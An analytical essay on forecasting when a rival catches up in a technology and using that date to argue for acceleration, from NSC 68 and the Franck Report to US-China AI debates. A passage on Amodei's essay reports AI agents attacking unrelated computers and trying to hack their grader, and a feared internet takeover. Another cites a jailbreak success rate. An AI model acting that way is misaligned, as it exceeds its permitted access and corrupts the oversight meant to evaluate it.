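# Forecasting when a rival will catch up, and using the forecast to justify speeding up

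## What a parity date is and how it supports an argument

In September 1948 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union would probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested it on 29 August 1949, as the historian Michael Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

The CIA was forecasting a parity date, the date by which a rival will catch up with the leader in some technology. Governments, and more recently companies, have made such forecasts about atomic bombs, bombers, missiles and artificial intelligence (AI). They have often cited the date as a reason to speed up their own work.

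Parity is the point at which a rival matches the leader on a stated measure, such as the number of weapons or the performance of AI models. A threshold is a fixed level of capability that matters even if the leader is further ahead. A parity date may refer to when the rival reaches either parity or a threshold. The lead, also called the rival's lag, is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the rival reaching it. Acceleration means deliberately speeding up or expanding one's own programme.

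The Soviet nuclear test of August 1949 shows why parity and threshold need separate words. The Soviet Union had crossed a threshold but was still far from parity. Gordin notes that Moscow kept quiet about the test partly because it feared the United States would attack before the Soviet Union had a stockpile.

### What the date refers to

A forecast may date a rival's first possession of a weapon, equal numbers, or equal performance.

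First possession is ambiguous, though it looks like the simplest of these. Gordin calls this the problem of specification. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to build one, running a reactor, producing the nuclear fuel, testing a device, holding a sizeable stockpile, or being able to deliver bombs to American cities. Many forecasters in the 1940s said "five years" without settling which of these they meant, so they agreed less than they seemed to. First possession is also a threshold, so its date does not depend directly on the leader's own progress. A larger American arsenal in 1949 would not in itself have changed the date of the Soviet test.

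A forecast of parity, or equal numbers, has to specify what is being counted. The US Defense Department projects that China will have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. According to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, independent researchers put the Chinese total at about 620 at the start of 2026, against roughly 3,700 in the US military stockpile, a ratio of about six to one. For deployed warheads, which are loaded on missiles or kept ready at bomber bases, the estimates are roughly 1,800 for the United States and 34 for China, or more than fifty to one. On either count, having 1,000 warheads would leave China well short of parity. Yet *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) observes that many in Washington see a sprint toward parity.

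A rival's count can also matter when it reaches a certain level, regardless of the leader's total. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze’s “Bludgeon”* reprints a passage from 1950 in which American planners called the day the Soviet Union would hold 200 atomic bombs a "critical date" because they expected about half of those bombs to reach their targets.

Equal performance is the hardest to pin down, because the leader keeps improving and people disagree about how to measure performance. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer American models. A claim of near-parity based on the July ranking would soon have been out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)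 places AI models on a single capability scale. The frontier (the best models at any given time) was gaining about 0.55 units a year on that scale, and the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress at that pace.

### The basic calculation

If both sides improve at steady rates, the date follows from one division:

**years to parity = gap ÷ (rival's yearly gain − leader's yearly gain)**

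The difference in brackets is the closing rate. A leader might score 100 on some index and gain 10 points a year, while a rival scores 92 and gains 12. The gap is 8 points and the closing rate is 2 points a year, so the rival catches up in 4 years, when both score 140. A rival gaining 11 points a year would take 8 years. A rival gaining 10 would never catch up, even though it improves as fast as the leader.

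In practice, an analyst would struggle to tell these rivals apart. Even an analyst who knew the rival's gain of 12 points to within 10 percent, which would be good work for most intelligence agencies, could say only that parity was between two and a half and ten years away.

Suppose both inputs are uncertain, with a gap of 8 ± 3 points and a closing rate of 2 ± 1 points a year. The earliest parity date comes from the smallest gap and the fastest closing rate (5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7 years), and the latest from the largest gap and the slowest rate (11 ÷ 1, or 11 years). Uncertainty about the rate widens the range more than uncertainty about the gap, even though the rate's margin is only a third as large in points. Varying only the rate, with the gap fixed at 8, gives 2.7 to 8 years, while varying only the gap, with the rate fixed at 2, gives 2.5 to 5.5 years.

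Part of the reason is that the closing rate is a small difference between two larger numbers, so an error of one point is small against a gain of 12 but is half of a difference of 2. The other part is that the gap is divided by the closing rate, which makes the date more sensitive to errors as the rate gets smaller. An error of a tenth of a point moves the date by about 0.2 years when the rate is near 2, and by about 0.8 years when it is near 1. The errors are also lopsided. If the rival closes one point a year faster than expected, parity comes 16 months early, but if it closes one point slower, parity comes four years late. With a margin of ± 2 points, there is no limit to how late parity could come.

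Forecasts of when China's nuclear arsenal will reach a given size depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. By the Pentagon's figures, the arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s through 2024, or roughly 100 warheads a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025. Starting from 620, the arsenal would pass 1,000 before the end of 2029 if it grew by 100 a year, and in 2045 if it grew by 20. Parity with a US stockpile that stayed at 3,700 would take about 31 years at the faster rate and about 154 years at the slower one. Disagreement about the present count matters far less. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate approximately 600 warheads instead of 620, which at the faster rate delays either date by about ten weeks.

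Steady rates are often a poor assumption. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two AI powers and splits the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each year, so it slows as the follower gets closer. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a year and the rival, 8 points behind, gains 12, with 8 coming from its own research and 4 from diffusion that closes half the gap per year. Dividing the gap by today's closing rate of 2 points a year gives parity in 4 years. But once the gap has shrunk to 4 points, diffusion supplies only 2 points a year, and the rival gains 10 in total, the same as the leader. The gap then stops shrinking, and the rival never reaches parity. More generally, Gan finds that a follower cannot overtake a leader who advances at least as fast as the follower's own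 research.

A forecast can also have catch-up built into its assumptions. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), an economic simulation of China and the United States, raises China's efficiency parameter along a fitted curve as the measured gap shrinks but keeps the US parameter fixed at 688. A leader modelled this way cannot pull away again. In the worked example, if the leader is held at 100, the rival catches up in eight months instead of four years.

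A lead given in months is different from the time to parity, though the two are easy to confuse. A rival can trail by six months indefinitely. In the example, the leader passed 92 points a little under ten months ago, so the lead is about ten months, while parity is four years away. The White House adviser David Sacks was describing a lead when he put the United States "maybe three to six months ahead" of China on AI models, in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.

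### From the date to the policy

A date recommends nothing by itself. To get from "the rival will draw level in four years" to "we should go faster", an advocate of acceleration needs five premises:

1. The rival will arrive by the date.
2. Arrival matters.
3. Speeding up postpones the arrival, or offsets it by leaving the leader better placed when it comes.
4. The rival will not respond in a way that cancels the gain.
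5. Haste costs less than losing the lead.

Public versions of the argument tend to be shorter. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the usual objection to US AI legislation, that if the country slows itself down, China will "just jump ahead and beat us". He called this argument "absolutely correct". It contains a forecast and hints at the stakes, but the listener has to supply the rest of the argument.

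A count or a score does not by itself show that reaching parity matters. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* cites a US projection of about 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 and potentially 1,500 by 2035. It treats the adequacy of the American force as a separate question, which depends on China's plans, US objectives, and Russian and Chinese doctrine.

Speeding up is appealing because a small increase in the leader's pace can delay parity by years. If the leader raises its yearly gain from 10 points to 11, the gap closes half as fast and parity moves from 4 years away to 8. But an equally small increase by the rival can cancel the delay. If the rival responds by going from 12 points a year to 13, parity is again 4 years away, and the two sides meet at 144 points instead of 140. They have the same time to prepare as before, but for a more powerful technology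 that both now hold.

If the parity date is when a rival reaches a threshold, the leader can delay it by speeding up only if that changes what the rival does or what the threshold is. A rival at 92 that gains 12 points a year reaches 140 in four years, however fast the leader moves. The leader can be further ahead by then, which is the "offset" in the third premise. It can also make the threshold harder to reach. For example, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a 1950 US policy paper, proposed a build-up that "might put off for some time the date" when a surprise attack would look advantageous to Moscow.

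This form of the argument for acceleration needs all five premises. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance and treats them as independent should give the whole argument about 33 percent. That figure is a little unfair to the advocate, because the premises are probably correlated and a leader might reasonably speed up as a precaution even if the rival only might catch up. But the less likely the rival is to catch up, the worse the consequences of its doing so must be, and the less harm speeding up must do, for the precaution to make sense.

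Three views of what a closing gap justifies divide over these premises roughly as follows.

| Premise | Speed up | Hold the rival back and use the lead for caution | Distrust the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will arrive by the date | Accepts | Accepts, unless someone hinders the rival | Doubts |
| Arrival matters | Accepts | Accepts | Asks which capability, and how much of it |
| Speeding up postpones or offsets it | Accepts | Accepts in part, but prefers to slow the rival | Doubts, or leaves open |
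| The rival will not cancel the gain | Accepts | Thinks controls on chips can survive the response | Doubts |
| Haste costs less than losing the lead | Accepts | Rejects | Mostly rejects |

President Donald Trump argued for speed in September 2026, a day after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Trump told reporters that the United States leads China in AI and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." According to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he also thought that winning would help address the technology's risks. By that reasoning, the harm from moving quickly matters very little because winning would make up for it.

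Anthropic also worries that China will catch up, but in *2028* (2026) it proposes slowing China's progress by tightening export controls on compute (the advanced chips that train and run AI models) and disrupting distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its premise about how the rival will respond is that the controls are unlikely to push China into building a chip industry able to challenge the American one, since it sees little evidence that they will. Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster, so it does not oppose all acceleration.

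This camp differs from the accelerationists over the risks of moving fast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for pacing, which means continuing to develop the most capable models, but more slowly than one could. Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the worked example, controls that cut the rival's progress from 12 points a year to 9 would let the leader slow to 9 as well and keep its 8-point lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the US has room to pace for a different reason, which is that its advantage of about nine times the compute matters more than its research lead of a few months.

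Sceptics question the assumptions behind the argument. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead on, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Zhang questions extrapolation itself. Since the 1960s, the size of China's nuclear force has depended on who its leaders judged to be the main adversary. A rival building toward what it considers enough may stop well before parity, or build more if the adversary looks more threatening.

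In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian objects that much of the evidence for China's "catching up" in AI concerns talent, electricity and data, which don't necessarily advance the frontier. Qian also asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Until someone specifies a sufficient lead, even a distant parity date can't count as a reason to slow down.

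## The case for speeding up before the rival catches up

American officials wrote an unusually complete version of this case in the spring of 1950. On 31 January that year, President Harry Truman, who had just approved research on the hydrogen bomb, asked the State and Defense Departments to re-examine American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's new atomic capability. Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the study, and its report, *NSC 68*, went to Truman on 7 April. Nitze's group gave a year, 1954, and most of the reasoning behind it.

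### How 1954 became the critical date

The reasoning started from a forecast of Soviet bomb production. The CIA estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet plants could produce, and the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed with its figures. The left-hand columns below show these figures as given in the National Security Council paper. The last column applies the paper's assumption that 40 to 60 percent of the bombs would reach their targets.

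| Date | Forecast Soviet stockpile | Bombs reaching their targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10–20 | 4–12 |
| Mid-1951 | 25–45 | 10–27 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 | 18–54 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 | 28–81 |
| Mid-1954 | 200 | 80–120 |

NSC 68 judged that 100 atomic bombs on American targets would "seriously damage this country". If half its bombs reached their targets, the Soviet Union would need 200, which it was forecast to have by mid-1954. The paper did not expect a shortage of bombers to delay that date, because American intelligence already credited the Soviet Union with more than enough aircraft to carry its bombs.

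The date was less certain than it looked. The United States had no proper estimate of Soviet bombing accuracy, so the 40 to 60 percent was a planning assumption, and the drafters gave no calculation for the figure of 100 bombs. The forecast for 1954 is a single number, 200, while the forecast for 1953 is a range from 70 to 135. Even starting from 135, the Soviets would have had to add 65 bombs in a year to reach 200, and the upper estimate had risen by only 45 the year before. The lower estimates rise by 15, then 20, then 25. If that pattern had continued, the Soviet Union would have had 100 bombs in mid-1954 and would not have reached 200 until about the start of 1957.

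The hit rate also matters, but less. Landing 100 bombs would take 167 at a 60 percent hit rate and 250 at 40 percent. Combining the two uncertainties puts the critical date anywhere between the end of 1953 and early 1958.

The drafters acknowledged some of this. The forecast covered only plants that analysts knew about or could deduce, so it would be too low if others existed and too high if the known ones ran into trouble. They worried more about a low forecast, because the United States might then feel safe for longer than it should.

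### From the date to the build-up

Nitze's group thought a Soviet arsenal of this size would be dangerous even if the American one stayed larger, because striking first in an atomic war would bring a large advantage. They warned in the National Security Council paper that once Moscow believed a surprise attack could cancel American superiority, it "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth", so two large arsenals could provoke a war instead of preventing one.

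NSC 68 argued that building more American bombs would not be enough, because they would make retaliation more effective without removing the temptation to strike first. Its forecast of serious damage assumed that the Soviets would achieve surprise and meet only the defences the United States had already planned. Better air defence, warning systems and civil defence could therefore postpone the danger, even if Soviet factories kept producing bombs at the same rate. NSC 68 also called for much larger conventional forces, partly so that the United States and its allies could survive a first blow and go on to win. Its conclusions described existing plans as "dangerously inadequate".

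The drafters also had a reply to the worry that Moscow would match the effort. The Soviet economy was about a quarter the size of the American one in 1949, at $65 billion against $250 billion, and they believed it was already working close to its limit, while the United States had barely begun to mobilise. A race in total output favours the side with spare capacity. But in the same passage the drafters conceded that a dictatorship can concentrate on a single project more easily than a democracy can in peacetime, and gave the Soviet atomic bomb as an example. This weakens their argument where it matters most, because a government with a much smaller economy can still build 200 bombs if it gives them priority.

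Leon Keyserling, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, thought the United States could afford the build-up. In a National Security Council paper in December 1950, he estimated that security spending would peak at about $70 billion a year, or 25 percent of national output, compared with about 42 percent in the Second World War.

In the same series of papers, National Security Council staff wrote in September 1950 that the build-up might raise the risk of global war during its first two or three years. They accepted this risk because they thought the alternative was piecemeal defeat. The case for acceleration in 1950 therefore depended on a few years of higher risk being better than a permanently weaker position afterwards.

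Other agencies were soon planning backwards from the date. The National Security Resources Board, which was responsible for civilian mobilisation, drew up its *Comments on NSC/68 Programs* around the end of May 1950. It wanted minimum stocks of copper, rubber, tin and dozens of other materials physically in the country by mid-1954. Its draft civil defence budget rose from $470 million in fiscal 1951 to a peak of $3.6 billion in fiscal 1954, which ended that June.

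The date also became more definite as it passed from Nitze's group to the Board. The group had estimated that the Soviets could do serious damage in about four years, or "four or five years" in its conclusions. The Board assumed that the Soviets could strike a "lethal" blow by mid-1954 "at the latest".

In a 1993 lecture, Nitze denied that his group had expected a war in 1954. They had meant "a year of increased danger", when the Soviet Union could threaten enough damage to deter the United States from using nuclear weapons first. This concern differs somewhat from the fear of a surprise attack and is arguably stronger. The Western allies had fewer conventional forces than the Soviet Union and relied on the American nuclear threat to protect Europe. They would lose part of that protection once the Soviet Union could retaliate, even if it never attacked the United States.

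### What officials objected to in 1950

Several officials who read the drafts doubted that the conclusions followed. Llewellyn Thompson, a Soviet specialist and the deputy assistant secretary of state for European affairs, complained in *Draft report to the President and the State–Defense Staff study* that Nitze's group recommended a sharp increase in military spending without discussing current or planned US spending. He suspected that a proper review would find "no very great increase" necessary, only a better use of existing money.

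This objection seems right as far as it goes. A forecast of Soviet strength can show that there is a danger, but it can't show how much more to spend unless someone compares it with existing plans and estimates the cost of the difference. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he said in 1953 that the group had thought the whole security effort should cost about $50 billion a year, and that other officials would never have agreed to the paper had it included such a figure. Forty years later he gave a more respectable reason for leaving it out, saying that Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted the government to settle the policy before the cost. Either way, the officials who endorsed the paper endorsed a rapid build-up without being told its estimated cost.

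Willard Thorp, the assistant secretary of state for economic affairs, disputed the claim that the Soviet Union was steadily reducing the American economic lead. He thought the evidence showed that the gap was "widening in our favor". He also doubted that so much Soviet investment was going into military strength, and suspected that more of it went into housing.

Thorp and the drafters may both have been right, because they could have been measuring different things. If Soviet output grew by 8 percent a year and American output by 3 percent, Soviet output would rise from 26 to 27 percent of the American level after one year. But the gap in dollars would grow from $185 billion to about $187 billion, and it would keep growing for nearly eight years. The drafters could truthfully say that the gap was closing in relative terms, but parity would take about 28 years. Relative growth would therefore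 have been a poor reason to hurry before 1954, and the urgency came from the bomb forecast instead.

George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, two of the State Department's leading Soviet experts, questioned the drafters' account of Soviet intentions. Bohlen insisted that Soviet leaders cared most about holding power at home, then about controlling their satellites, and only after that about spreading communism. Nitze changed the wording but, as he recalled in his lecture, never satisfied them. The disagreement matters because the drafters' argument holds only if Soviet leaders would attack when they thought they could win. Kennan also wrote in February 1950 that the Soviet bomb's arrival a year or two early was "of no fundamental significance".

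Some of the intelligence was also wrong. The CIA estimated that the Soviet army had about 175 combat-capable divisions. Analysts later found that a third of these were at full strength, a third at half strength and a third little more than skeletons, the equivalent of roughly 90 full divisions, or about half the CIA's figure. This error affects how many conventional forces the West needed to match, but not the bomb forecast.

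The National Security Resources Board recorded disputes among the agencies working on the programme over what atomic forces the Soviet Union might have by 1954, whether it would use them, and whether American defences could delay the critical date. The Board thought that no amount of spending could produce a defence more than 50 percent effective by 1954 or later.

A plan that relied partly on defences could gain useful time from even a leaky one, provided that the Soviets did not respond by building bombs faster. A defence that stopped half of the bombs that would otherwise have arrived would double the stockpile Moscow needed, from 200 to 400. If Soviet factories added 65 bombs a year, they would need about three years to make up the difference.

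The Board wanted the best defences obtainable and a bomber force that could retaliate, and it preferred the risk of preparing too much to the risk of losing millions of lives. This precautionary form of the argument holds even when the date the rival will catch up is quite uncertain, but it is much less useful for deciding how large the build-up should be.

### What the Korean War did to the budget

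The first Soviet atomic test had not persuaded Truman to spend more. Fordham (1997) points out in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* that Truman approved cuts to the military budget on 30 September 1949, a week after announcing the test. The demand for rearmament also predated the test. In the spring of 1949, Nitze took part in planning that estimated it would cost $45 billion to stop a Soviet attack at the Rhine, and he feared that Congress would provide only $1 billion in military aid.

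Fordham attributes the change of policy to changes in personnel. Between autumn 1949 and spring 1950, Keyserling replaced Edwin Nourse, an economic adviser who feared deficits, and Nitze replaced Kennan. Frank Pace, who had proposed the 1949 cuts, left the Bureau of the Budget. His successor sent a more junior official, William Schaub, to the committee working out the programme. Schaub objected vigorously to the cost, apparently without effect. On this account, people who already wanted a build-up used the 1954 date as an argument, but they gained influence for other reasons. Acheson later wrote that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top government, although Nitze disputed that description.

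Before North Korea invaded South Korea in late June 1950, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson was holding the military to about $13 billion a year. After the invasion, Truman eventually endorsed a defence budget of $48.2 billion for fiscal 1951. When Chinese troops launched a massive counterattack in November, he asked Congress for an extra $16.8 billion at once, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department brought the 1954 force targets forward to June 1952. They changed the date because of the fighting in Korea, without a new estimate of how many bombs the Soviets would have.

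Historians disagree about whether rearmament would have happened without the war. Fordham argues that Truman had decided on some form of it by the spring. The White House was planning a major presidential speech and had dropped national health insurance from its list of urgent legislation, and Johnson had told colleagues privately that his economy drive was over. This is good evidence that spending was going to rise, but weak evidence that it would have more than tripled. On 23 May Truman told budget officials that the programme was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think", and many in Congress wanted further cuts. The war probably accounts for most of the size and speed of the increase.

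### Eisenhower's objection to planning for a crisis year

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and wanted a defence that the country could afford "for a long and indefinite period of time". He said it could not consist of "sudden, blind responses to a series of fire-alarm emergencies". He worried partly that heavy military spending would help the Soviets by damaging the American economy. In a statement of 30 April 1953, which opens Cornell University Press' *A New Look for National Security*, Eisenhower warned that military and economic planning had to go together, because a troubled economy would put the country's military position in constant jeopardy.

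This objection applies even if the forecast is right. If the Soviets had 200 bombs in 1954, they would have more in 1955 and more again in 1960. Forces that peak in the critical year would then have to stay at that level, at great expense, or shrink while the danger is still growing. Nitze's side could reply that they had never planned to disarm in 1955, and National Security Council staff had written in 1950 that the build-up should last as long as the threat did. But they would then be conceding a good deal to Eisenhower, because the size of an effort that must last for decades should depend on what the country can sustain, and much less on a single date.

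A columnist for the New York Herald Tribune (1953) argued for more spending by asking who would not rather be a bankrupt American than an atom-bombed one. Anyone would prefer bankruptcy, but that supports more spending only if the extra money makes an attack much less likely, which was the point in dispute.

The absence of a Soviet attack in 1954 is little evidence of whether Nitze's group was right, because they had forecast a capability, and because the build-up may have helped to deter an attack. The capability was more limited than their remark about plentiful bombers suggests. The main Soviet long-range bomber, the Tu-4, was a copy of the American B-29 and could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight. The danger was still real, since Moscow might have been willing to sacrifice the planes and crews in an all-out war. But having enough aircraft to carry its bombs did not mean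 the Soviet Union could land 100 of them on the United States.

### The same argument about AI

US officials who want to move faster on AI make a similar case with much less evidence. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration described a race with other countries for global dominance in AI and compared it to the space race. It proposed speeding up through lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres and power supplies, and holding China back through stricter enforcement of export controls. The plan gives no date by which China might catch up and no estimate of how far ahead the United States was.

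In 2025, David Sacks estimated that the United States led China by three to six months, but a single estimate can't show whether the lead is shrinking. Trump justified his call for speed in September 2026 by claiming that the United States was ahead, but he gave no date for China catching up and no measurement of the lead. Well over six months had passed since Sacks's estimate, and Trump still did not think that China had caught up.

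Even without a forecast of when China will catch up, a short lead can support an argument against slowing down, because the slowdown itself would close the gap. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China advances at the current American pace. If American companies stop, China draws level in six months. If they drop to half speed, it draws level in a year. With a three-month lead, those times are three months and six months. This is probably the strongest version of the administration's position, and it is easier to defend than a forecast that China will overtake the United States by a particular year.

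This arithmetic depends on China keeping its pace when the leader slows. If Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models, as in Gan's model of a follower that gains from diffusion, slowing the leader also slows the follower, and the lead lasts longer than calculated.

An argument against slowing down does not by itself justify speeding up. Data centres and power plants take years to build, so much of what the Action Plan would accelerate could not take effect within three to six months. Those projects would help only if the contest lasts for years, and in that case Sacks's figure is not a deadline.

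The larger difference from 1950 is that Nitze's group described the danger in specific terms. They estimated how many bombs the Soviet Union would have, how many would reach their targets, and what damage they would do, so Thompson, Thorp and others had definite claims to dispute. To make a comparable case about AI, someone would have to name a capability, such as a system that could disable a power grid or take over most AI research, estimate when China would have it, and explain what speeding up would let the United States do by then that it otherwise could not. Neither the Action Plan nor the remarks by Sacks and Trump are that specific.

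## The case for holding the rival back and using the lead for caution

A leader can also extend its lead by denying the rival what it needs to catch up, and use the time to make the technology safer or negotiate limits. Seven scientists working on the American atomic bomb made an early version of this argument in June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test and nearly five years before Nitze's group finished NSC 68.

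### The Franck Report and the American monopoly

The physicist James Franck chaired a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) expected a nuclear arms race to begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. They thought other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to draw even if the Americans kept up intensive work. The shorter figure is roughly a forecast of when a rival would build its first bomb, and the longer one is a forecast of when it would reach parity. The shorter forecast was nearly right, since the first Soviet test came four years and three weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

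The committee saw little hope of extending those years by denying rivals knowledge or materials. Soviet physicists had understood the basic science by 1940 and could retrace the American steps. Western powers controlled the largest known uranium deposits, but a country covering a fifth of the world's land would probably find some of its own. The committee also did not think building faster would help. A larger American arsenal would not protect American cities from a surprise attack, and a rival afraid of being outgunned might be tempted to strike first, a fear Nitze's group later shared. Franck and colleagues saw only two solutions: international control of atomic energy or the dispersal of American cities and industry.

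The same forecast led the committee to two opposite recommendations. If an agreement was possible, the United States should demonstrate the bomb before representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and offer to renounce it. If no agreement was possible, it should keep the bomb secret for as long as it could, because revealing it would start the race. The committee expected a new production method to yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. If secrecy had lasted that long and rivals had then needed another three or four years, the first rival bomb would have been eight to ten years away. Either way, the committee had a reason not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning.

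The second course works only if rivals wait for proof before they start. The Soviet Union did not wait, because its spies had already reported on the American project. The committee warned that leaks could set off the race anyway. It also thought that secret development might make other countries more distrustful and an agreement harder to reach.

The committee suggested two methods of control: rationing uranium ore under resident inspectors, or accounting for every pound mined. Governments could also dilute bomb fuel, so that a country that cheated would need two or three years to develop a way of purifying it, and the others would have that long to respond. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a board under David Lilienthal wrote for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, developed this idea of warning time. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium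 mines and the dangerous plants, and spread the plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the seizure would alert the other countries, which would have plants of their own and time to respond. The board regarded the American monopoly as temporary and wanted to trade it for an agreement while it lasted.

Officials ignored the Franck Report in 1945, although the Carnegie Endowment (2005) called it a prescient warning. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan got as far as the United Nations, where Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version in June 1946. The Soviets wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before controls were in place, the Americans wanted controls first, and the talks failed. A forecast that the rival will catch up soon makes such a bargain more urgent for the leader but less valuable to the rival. Moscow had little reason to concede much to end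 a monopoly that it expected to break within a few years.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The modern version of this view depends on a bottleneck in advanced chips, because American companies and their allies dominate their design and manufacture. Franck's committee could not find a similar bottleneck in uranium. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also expects the advantage to compound, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

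Anthropic put the American lead in model performance at "at least several months". It thought Chinese companies had stayed that close by getting around the export controls. Some smuggled chips, and US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Others rented American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was legal because US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the law to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Chinese companies also used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for distillation.

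The paper's two scenarios depend on whether Washington stops this. In the first, it spends more on enforcement, closes the offshore route, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment, and makes clear in law that such distillation is illegal. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China does not match that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. In the second, it leaves the gaps open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

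China gains even more in the second scenario because it deploys its slightly weaker models faster in its economy, armed forces and cyber operations. Anthropic wants democracies to adopt AI faster and to export American systems because better models are worth less if the rival makes more use of its own.

The scenarios illustrate Anthropic's claim but do not test it. One combines strict controls with a long lead, and the other combines loose controls with a short one. Neither covers the case where the US tightens the controls and China stays close anyway.

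ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers some outside support for the lower end of the 12-to-24-month range. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following, which means catching up cheaply by using what the leader has already discovered, published, sold or failed to protect. But export controls cannot stop fast-followers from reading published research or copying methods that American labs have already proved. Ending distillation alone might therefore leave the lead short of a year, and tighter limits on chips would have to make up the difference.

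Anthropic also argues that near-parity would weaken safety work, because companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models.

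These figures are a reason to worry about China leading. They provide little evidence about whether a close race makes companies careless, which would require comparing the same companies when the gap was wide and when it was narrow. Even with a long lead over China, American companies would still race one another for customers and investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls that race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Unless something makes the companies use a national lead to improve safety, they may go on competing as before. In Anthropic's good scenario, the lead gives time to set rules, but nobody slows down and the lead keeps growing.

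### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei came to favour using the lead to slow down. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind partly because he believed progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

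Amodei wrote that any slowdown by democracies must be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted and criticised in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If democracies slowed by more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects would then risk losing control of their AI or, if they avoided that, be able to dominate democracies militarily.

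A six-month lead allows a total of only six months of delay if China keeps its pace. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which is two to four times as long. His plan therefore needs a larger lead than the United States appears to have. In May, Anthropic wanted to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be just enough.

Controls on the rival may not widen the lead in time. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei expected controls on chips, chipmaking equipment, remote access and the theft of models to widen the lead over the next three to five years. But the dangerous swarm might be less than a year away, so democracies might need much of the extra time before the controls had produced it. Some controls may work faster. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column, cites a Reuters report that tougher controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within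 weeks. That is encouraging for Amodei, but a few weeks' results can't show that a lead will grow to a year or more.

An agreement with China would loosen the limit, because both sides could slow down together. According to Kumari, Amodei wanted any agreement to have strong verification, or to be narrow enough that breaking it would not give the violator an overwhelming military advantage. He ranked possible agreements by difficulty, with bans on certain dangerous uses the easiest and a cap on the speed at which AI improves itself among the hardest. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that nobody can verify such a cap from outside, because a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Franck's committee faced an easier verification problem, because inspectors can weigh uranium ore.

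### The waiting period

In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He instead outlined a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The company could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

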